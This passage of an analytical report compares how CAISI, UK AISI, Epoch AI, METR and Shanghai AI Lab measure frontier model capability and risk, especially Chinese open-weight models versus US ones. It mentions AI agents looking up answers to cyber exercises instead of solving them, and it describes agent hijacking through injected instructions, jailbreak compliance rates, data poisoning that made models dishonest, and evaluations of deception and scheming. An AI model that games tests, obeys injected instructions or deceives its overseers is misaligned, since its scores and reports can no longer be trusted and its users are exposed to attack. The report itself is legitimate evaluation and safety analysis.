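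That pattern fits the suspicion that V4 Pro's public scores overstate its ability, but doesn't prove it. PortBench is also the harder test, and an easier test would show a smaller gap between the models even if neither had seen the answers. The hacking exercises weaken the case a little further, because they are public and V4 Pro still did badly on them. V4 Pro may just be weaker at long tasks that require tools, a weakness that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made less visible.

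CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. A monitor that doesn't do this could run 20 tests and publish only the nine that supported its view, and readers couldn't tell. The commitment matters especially for CAISI because it has a duty to promote US industry. But it doesn't make the choice of benchmarks neutral. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the weight, because the hacking exercises and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain. If all nine counted equally, those three would carry one-third of the weight and the lag would probably be shorter.

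Other people can't inspect a monitor's held-out tasks, so they have to take the monitor's word that the tasks are fair. Keeping the tasks private is also harder with an API, since every query passes through the provider's computers. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never received the questions.

Other public comparisons are closer to DeepSeek's view. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 finds only a small gap between US and Chinese models on public leaderboards. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, took this to mean that the conventional view that China is six to eight months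 behind no longer held.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 argues that the answer depends on what the benchmarks measure, and does not take the ranking at face value. Kimi K3 came out 49 days after Opus 4.8, scaling01 notes, so the ranking alone would imply a lag of less than two months.

Government testers found a larger gap in one dangerous area, cyber capability. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was significantly below the most recent US frontier models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. The two institutes also placed it on the IRT scale for cyber capability, but with a wider margin of error than other models because they had results from only one benchmark of 41 tasks.

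For V4 Pro, eight months is a more credible estimate than two of the lag on difficult tasks that a model has not been trained on. Epoch AI, which has no duty to promote US industry, also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. But the eight-month figure applies to one model and one suite. CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), used a somewhat different suite without ARC-AGI-2 and found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a US model from the previous December, a lag of about six months.

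### How far open-weight models trail on cyberattacks

UK AISI measured how long open-weight models take to match the hacking skill of closed models because defenders can use that time to prepare. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor its users, block them or withdraw the model. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. From internal tests, the institute had estimated 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

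UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a technically minded beginner to ones that normally need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro thus lagged the frontier on this range by more than seven months, close to CAISI's overall figure. UK AISI considers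 the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model may stall either when it can't hack a particular machine or when it loses track of a long plan.

The two governments' institutes agree, which is useful, although they work closely together and use similar methods. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open-weight models' capabilities because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

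Open-weight models can be fewer months behind closed models without being closer in capability. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February, but in April two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had recorded. On CAISI's hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while GPT-5.5, which is two months older, scored 71%. UK AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will make the same jump.

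### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to a much larger collection of results. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and gathers other scores from independent leaderboards, benchmark creators and developers' reports. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark that gives a model's expected score at each level of general capability. Unlike in CAISI's version, the curves differ in steepness as well as difficulty. If a benchmark's curve is steep, scores rise from failing to near-perfect within a narrow range of capability, so the benchmark separates models well in that range but saturates quickly. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive an ECI score.

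Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

Scores can change after publication because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together and repeats the calculation as results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model an ECI of 166, while the November newsletter gives it 169. A two- or three-point difference between models is therefore weak evidence about which is better.

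Developers may report only the benchmarks that make their models look good. Epoch AI limits this bias by adding results that it or others publish regardless of the outcome. This is a weaker version of CAISI's advance commitment. A single score also doesn't show where each model is strong. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led the general index but scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, the latter below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

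### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need far less than 12 hours to do the work.

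The curve has almost the same form as CAISI's formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β (beta) is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of h serves as the model's capability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates a task's difficulty from which models fail it, whereas METR uses the time it takes people. Human time is an easy unit to understand, but METR's method works only if tasks that take people longer are also steadily harder for AI.

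That assumption is only partly right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and IRT. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well.

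The measurement is least reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the larger suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the uncertainty was large again for stronger models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the suite was nearly saturated and that people had often guessed how long humans would need for the long tasks instead of measuring it.

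The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that comparisons between leading models are almost meaningless. Its upper end is more than 12 times its lower end, which is over three and a half doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that pace, the interval covers about 15 months of progress.

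The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human working times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. Multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

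More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but adding them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a new analysis of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

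### Which of these measurements need only an API

IRT needs only a record of which tasks each model solved, so any customer with enough money can produce a capability scale. Epoch AI can add a model to the ECI without running it if others have published its scores. METR can also measure a public model's time horizon through the API. METR's main obstacle is the cost of timing people on the tasks.

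The government comparisons needed more than ordinary API access. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the US models' capability through APIs with the system-level safeguards off, and ran the Chinese models itself from downloaded weights. Anyone with the hardware could repeat the tests of the Chinese models, but not those of the US models.

A monitor with only a customer's account would probably find a smaller US lead, particularly in hacking and biology, because filters would block some of the closed models' answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected evaluators of that model in June 2026. When its safeguards flagged a prompt, the API returned a refusal, and evaluators had to either count it as a failure or send the prompt to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks in its index. If a filter blocked a random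 8% of a test's tasks and refusals counted as failures, a model that would otherwise score 80% would score about 74%.

Developers can apply the same statistics to their own models. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, using a version of the ECI that combined internal and external benchmarks. The lags that outsiders calculate from public models exclude any lead that developers have with unreleased models.

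### What capability scores say about risk

A capability scale is most useful for measuring how quickly the frontier is moving and estimating how long it will take for today's best abilities to appear in models anyone can download. It can also help a monitor decide which new models to put through expensive tests for specific dangers.

However, a general score is a poor guide to any one danger. Of CAISI's five domains, only cyber directly measures a potentially harmful skill, and none covers the practical work of making a biological or chemical weapon. GLM-5.2's overall capability matched that of a US model from December 2025, but its cyber capability matched that of one from February 2026, so estimating its cyber capability from its overall score would have placed it two months too far behind.

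The scores also leave out a model's safeguards, any tendency to act against its operators, and its price, which affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. The difference was much larger in UK AISI's tests, where a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

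High scores do not guarantee useful work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye, reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average in October 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that a month later, the two models at the top of the ECI still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One reason is that developers can most easily train models on tasks with answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy.

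In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of capability. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Lewis argues that for some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters far more than any later improvement.

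A 400-point gain on the IRT scale always means tenfold odds of success on tasks like those in the suite, but equal changes in odds can have very different consequences. A model's odds of completing a dangerous attack rise about tenfold when its chance of success goes from 0.1% to 1%, and also when it goes from 50% to 91%. The first change might matter little to someone who can try only once, but it would raise an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from about 10% to 63%. The second change would make almost no difference to that attacker, who was already nearly certain to succeed.

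## Government reports on single foreign models

CAISI and UK AISI also publish reports on individual Chinese models. These reports cover matters that a general capability score leaves out, such as safeguards and resistance to attack. The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish such evaluations, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists "rapid-fire" evaluation of Chinese frontier models as part of CAISI's work. The table lists four of these reports but omits the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put the lag at eight months.

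| Models | Published | How the testers ran them | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Weights on local machines | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Methods of the DeepSeek report | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Downloaded weights on CAISI's servers | Capability, hijacking, refusals, jailbreaks |
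| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Before the weights were public | Cyber capability and safeguards |

### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally rather than through a vendor's API.

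The results therefore describe the models, not DeepSeek's own service. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accuses NIST of blurring the two. Prompts go to servers in China when people use DeepSeek's app or API, but not when they run the weights on their own machines.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI published detailed scores in December, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, to the comparison:

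| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
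| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The result depends on which US model V3.1 is compared with. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only US open-weight model in the table, on all but two, both of them cyber tests.

An AI agent with internet access can sometimes look up the answer to a hacking exercise. CAISI searched its records of the Cybench runs for this and found three cases involving GPT-5, one involving OpenAI's o3, and none involving DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the three cases could account for at most 7.5 of the 33.5 percentage points by which GPT-5 led DeepSeek's V3.1. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

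One US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) names as GPT-5 mini, performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less. By the following spring, however, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest US model on most of the benchmarks that CAISI compared. UK AISI found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time.

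CAISI's report also tested for agent hijacking, which it defines as an attacker putting malicious instructions into data that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a website. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked. It would be the same for rates of 1% and 12% as for rates of 5% and 60%, but the second pair would matter far more to a company deciding whether to use the model.

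When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. That difference is too large to dismiss, but it reflects how often the models comply more than how dangerous they are, because a model can respond to a malicious request without giving useful information.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025. NIST released the findings with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates", but the scores do not depend on that framing.

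### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Across the eight benchmarks in the table, it scored about 4 points higher than V3.1 on average, gaining 14 points on CVE-Bench and none on Cybench. It beat every US model on one mathematics test but trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on all the cyber and software tests.

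The report's most useful finding for other monitors is that Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship varied with the language of the question. CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the average share of Communist Party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but only 7% in English, and it showed little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. A monitor that tested only in English or only in Chinese would have misjudged how censored the model was in the other language.

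These percentages do not show whether censorship had grown since the DeepSeek report, because CAISI enlarged its set of questions and talking points between the two reports. It warns readers not to compare the reports' scores directly.

The model also had few users. A month after release, it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point. The report has no results on hijacking or jailbreaks, so it is much less useful than the DeepSeek report to a company deciding whether a model is safe to deploy.

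### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its report 22 days later. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards, so on those subjects CAISI's report mainly supplied missing results rather than checking Z.ai's claims.

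GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation. None of these attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

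Searching for new attacks is a better guide to real risk than testing public ones, because developers can train a model to resist public attacks and a determined attacker would try others. But this search covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

The results on refusals were mixed:

- **Openly malicious cyber requests.** CAISI sent 30 requests that clearly stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
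- **Exploit development.** CAISI gave the model ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It never refused.
- **Sensitive biology questions.** GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share than other Chinese models did, but a much larger share than US models did, and its answers were more detailed than theirs.

The contrast between the two cyber results suggests that the model's refusals depend on how a request is worded. An attacker could get help with the same work by leaving out the malicious purpose. Refusing all such work would also hinder defenders, who build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. The test had only ten tasks, so it can't establish that refusals are extremely rare. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten (0.75 to the power of 10).

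In the biology test, CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would therefore look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones. The test shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards block less, but not how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

All of these tests left the model's trained refusals in place, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. UK AISI, which tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro for its study of the open-weight lag, likewise found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but the institute still completed its tests.

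### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 23 July. The timing makes this the most interesting of the four reports, because a developer that hasn't yet published a model's weights can still add safeguards or delay their release.

The institutes' main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each flaw and gets partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

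Partial credit makes Kimi K3 look closer to the leading models than it was on the outcome that matters most. The most severe result in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20 (49%). Bad luck can't explain the difference, because even a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would have only about a 5% chance of failing all 41.

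The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI also used in its study of open-weight models. Kimi K3 made ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens for each:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that completed the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best two in earlier tests |

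The ten attempts averaged 17 steps, but one reached step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. One success in ten attempts also leaves the true success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%.

If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who can make seven independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 7). Repeated attempts against a real company would carry a risk that the simulation leaves out, because the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive tools and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also built a route into the network for the attacker to find.

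The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if directed to do so and given initial access. This finding describes what the model can do, while the statement that it is "significantly below" the frontier compares it with other models. News articles emphasised one or the other. Shen's article presented the results as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI, while TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the one successful attempt. The successful attempt matters more to a company with poor defences, because a model that can break in is a threat even if other models are more capable.

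The size of the gap also depends on which US models Kimi K3 is compared with. In the GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, CAISI gave ExploitBench scores of 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Those scores are only 6 and 9 points above Kimi K3's, while the unnamed leaders are 44 points above it. The two reports are not exactly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 3 points lower in the earlier one than in the later one, so the true gaps may be nearer 9 and 12 points. Even so, Kimi K3 was much closer to US models that were publicly available in the spring than the headline comparison suggests.

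### How the hosting set-up limited the Kimi K3 tests

The institutes say they ran only a selection of cyber evaluations because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They do not explain what those specifics were, who hosted the model or which tests they left out. The published results come from only one benchmark and one simulated network, whereas the GLM-5.2 report used nine capability benchmarks, a hijacking test and two question sets for testing refusals.

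As a result, the assessment gives no overall capability score for Kimi K3 and does not cover biology or hijacking. Its cyber score is based only on exploit development, so a model unusually good or bad at attacking one piece of browser software would get a misleading score.

The institutes report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Its low scores therefore probably reflect a lack of ability or limits in the testers' set-up, rather than refusals, which are a common worry in outside testing.

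The computing budget is one such limit. UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and even how fast the frontier appears to move. A well-funded attacker could go beyond 100 million tokens per attempt.

UK AISI said it would run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. UK AISI had listed no follow-up by 26 October, the date of the latest entries in its list of posts. By then, Moonshot had announced a successor with reduced hacking ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

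### What the comparison with US models permits

The US models in these reports did not run in the same form throughout. CAISI describes the arrangement in its GLM-5.2 report:

| Type of test | Closed US models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Trained refusals on, provider's filters off | Trained refusals on, no filters added |
| Hijacking and safeguards | Trained refusals and filters on, as in the public version | Trained refusals on, no filters added |

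Switching the filters off was the right choice for measuring capability, because blocked answers would have made the US lead look smaller than it was. The joint Kimi K3 assessment also tested its US models with the filters off. Its results are evidence of capability, and they help defenders judge what open-weight models may be able to do once they catch up with the US models.

These results do not show which model would be most useful to a criminal today. A criminal with an ordinary account gets the US models with filters, but can run Kimi K3 without any. If filters randomly blocked more than 58% of the leading US models' successful work on ExploitBench, those models' average score would fall from 76% to below Kimi K3's 32%, and Kimi K3 would be more useful. The assessment has no results for the filtered US models, so it does not show whether this happens.

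The safeguard tests compare products as people can get them. They support the conclusion that someone running GLM-5.2 at home will get answers to more sensitive biology questions than a customer of the tested US models will. A company choosing between these options can use that result directly.

The US models' scores reflect both training and filters, while GLM-5.2's reflect training alone, so the same result does not show that Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic or OpenAI does. To separate the effects of training and filters, CAISI would have to ask the US models the biology questions with their filters off. It had versions without filters for the capability tests, but it reports no safeguard results for them.

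The results do not describe Z.ai's own service, because CAISI did not query the Chinese developers' APIs. CAISI warns that tests of those APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Z.ai may run filters around its hosted model, as US companies do.

The GLM-5.2 safeguard tests compared only closed US models with only open-weight Chinese ones, so part of the apparent gap between countries is a difference between open and closed models. Testing a US open-weight model alongside GLM-5.2 would show how much of the gap comes from the decision to publish weights and how much from the way Chinese developers train their models. CAISI had already included a US open-weight model, gpt-oss, in its DeepSeek evaluation.

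## Test suites from public laboratories and universities

CAISI picks Chinese models to evaluate and uses US ones for comparison. Public laboratories and universities usually start from a list of risks and run the same tests on every major model they can access, including those from their own country. Some of the broadest suites come from China. The publicly funded Shanghai AI Laboratory, which produced one of them, also uses the test scores to advise on whether a developer should deploy a model.

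### From a threat scenario to a verdict

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) starts by describing how a harm could come about. Each threat scenario has three elements: the deployment environment (the setting the model works in and the resources it has there), the threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do).

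The lab then uses red lines to mark outcomes it considers intolerable, and yellow lines as early warnings that a model may be capable enough to contribute to one. A developer can deploy a model in the green zone, below both lines, but must keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

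The lab wrote two scenarios for cyber offence. In the first, a person with some hacking knowledge uses a model to attack known flaws faster. The model works in an isolated copy of Kali Linux, an operating system with hacking tools already installed, and has unrestricted internet access. The lab measured this ability with the 40 hacking exercises in CyBench. Each model got one run per exercise, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer.

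A model's safety score is 1 minus the share of hacking exercises it solves. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved the most, 25%, so it had the lowest score, 0.75. The lab set the yellow line at 0.6, which a model crosses by solving more than 16 of the 40 exercises.

In the second scenario, the model carries out the attack by itself. The lab used PACEbench, which then had 15 tasks, and set the yellow line at a safety score of 0.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the line. Its attack score was 41.7%, which gives a safety score of 0.583.

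The PACEbench line has a clearer meaning than the CyBench one because of how the lab weighted the tasks. Nine single flaws account for 30% of the score, three networks of several machines for 20%, a chained attack for 20% and two firewalls for 30%. A model that solved only the single-flaw and network tasks, and solved all of them, would score 50%, just short of the yellow zone. To cross the line, it would also have to get past a firewall or complete the chained attack. In July 2025, a few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a well-maintained one or completed the chain.

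### How much the lines can bear

The lab proposed both cyber thresholds after seeing its results, and every model it had tested was on the safe side of them. It gave no calculation linking a score of 0.6 or 0.5 to how much a model would help an attacker. Thresholds chosen this way can still warn about later models, but the first group's passing them is weak evidence that those models are safe.

The verdict also depends on elicitation. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B solved 5% of the CyBench exercises with its reasoning mode off and 17.5% with it on. By CAISI's later scores on the same benchmark, GPT-5, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 would all have been over Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line, and DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would have been exactly on it. CAISI used a different set-up, so its scores don't show that the lab misjudged the models it tested, but the green verdict was soon out of date for the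 frontier as a whole. It may never have been right for the whole frontier, because the lab hadn't tested Opus 4, which was already on sale.

Shanghai AI Lab said it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the yellow lines for cyber offence, and it advised developers to add safeguards to models near those lines. It set no numerical red line for cyber offence because it considers current benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic, and it wants security experts to make the final judgement. So for cyber offence, the finding that no model crossed a red line means only that the lab saw no sign of a crossing, not that the models passed a test for one.

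In biology, the lab distinguished four kinds of attacker, from novices working at home to groups with hundreds of researchers, and six stages of an attack, from the first idea to making the harm worse after release. But it tested the models with written benchmarks and did not measure how much they help people in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1% of the errors planted in the protocols of BioLP-Bench, while human experts found 38.4%. The lab concluded that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models.

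These were its verdicts for all seven areas:

| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
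| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

The second area's name is a little misleading. The lab was testing whether a model appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing different ones, not whether it can do AI research.

The lab tested 18 models. It ran ten from downloaded weights on its own machines and reached the other eight through APIs. Five of those eight were closed US models, and three were open-weight models that it chose not to run itself: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1. Its DeepSeek results therefore apply to a hosted service, including any filters on it, whereas CAISI's apply to the model alone.

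### What changed in February 2026

For the next edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose 13 newer models, seven with public weights and six without. They updated five of the seven areas, leaving collusion and the combined biology and chemistry area unchanged.

Some of the new experiments were about how a model's behavior can worsen after release. The lab found that contaminating 1–5% of the data used for further training could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. It also studied agents that pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools, and found that safety reminders protected them only superficially. Agents that used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe. In the new persuasion tests, recent reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at changing opinions, but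 the opinions were those of other AI models, not people.

The lab expanded PACEbench to 32 tasks, more than double the original number, and shifted weight from single flaws and firewalls to networks and chained attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-max, scored 0.190.

The test became harder between the two editions, so the fall in the top score from 0.417 to 0.335 is not evidence that models became less dangerous. If the lab kept the yellow line at 0.5, a model would now need more skill to cross it, and the warning would come later. The lab's 2025 overview gave a zone for nearly every experiment, but the 2026 overview lists experiments without zones.

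The new edition also contradicts itself on whether any model broke into the three websites protected by up-to-date firewalls. According to the text, none did, but the results table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 on these tasks, which is one success in three. If the text is right, Claude's overall score should be about 0.27 and MiniMax's should fall from 0.153 to 0.086.

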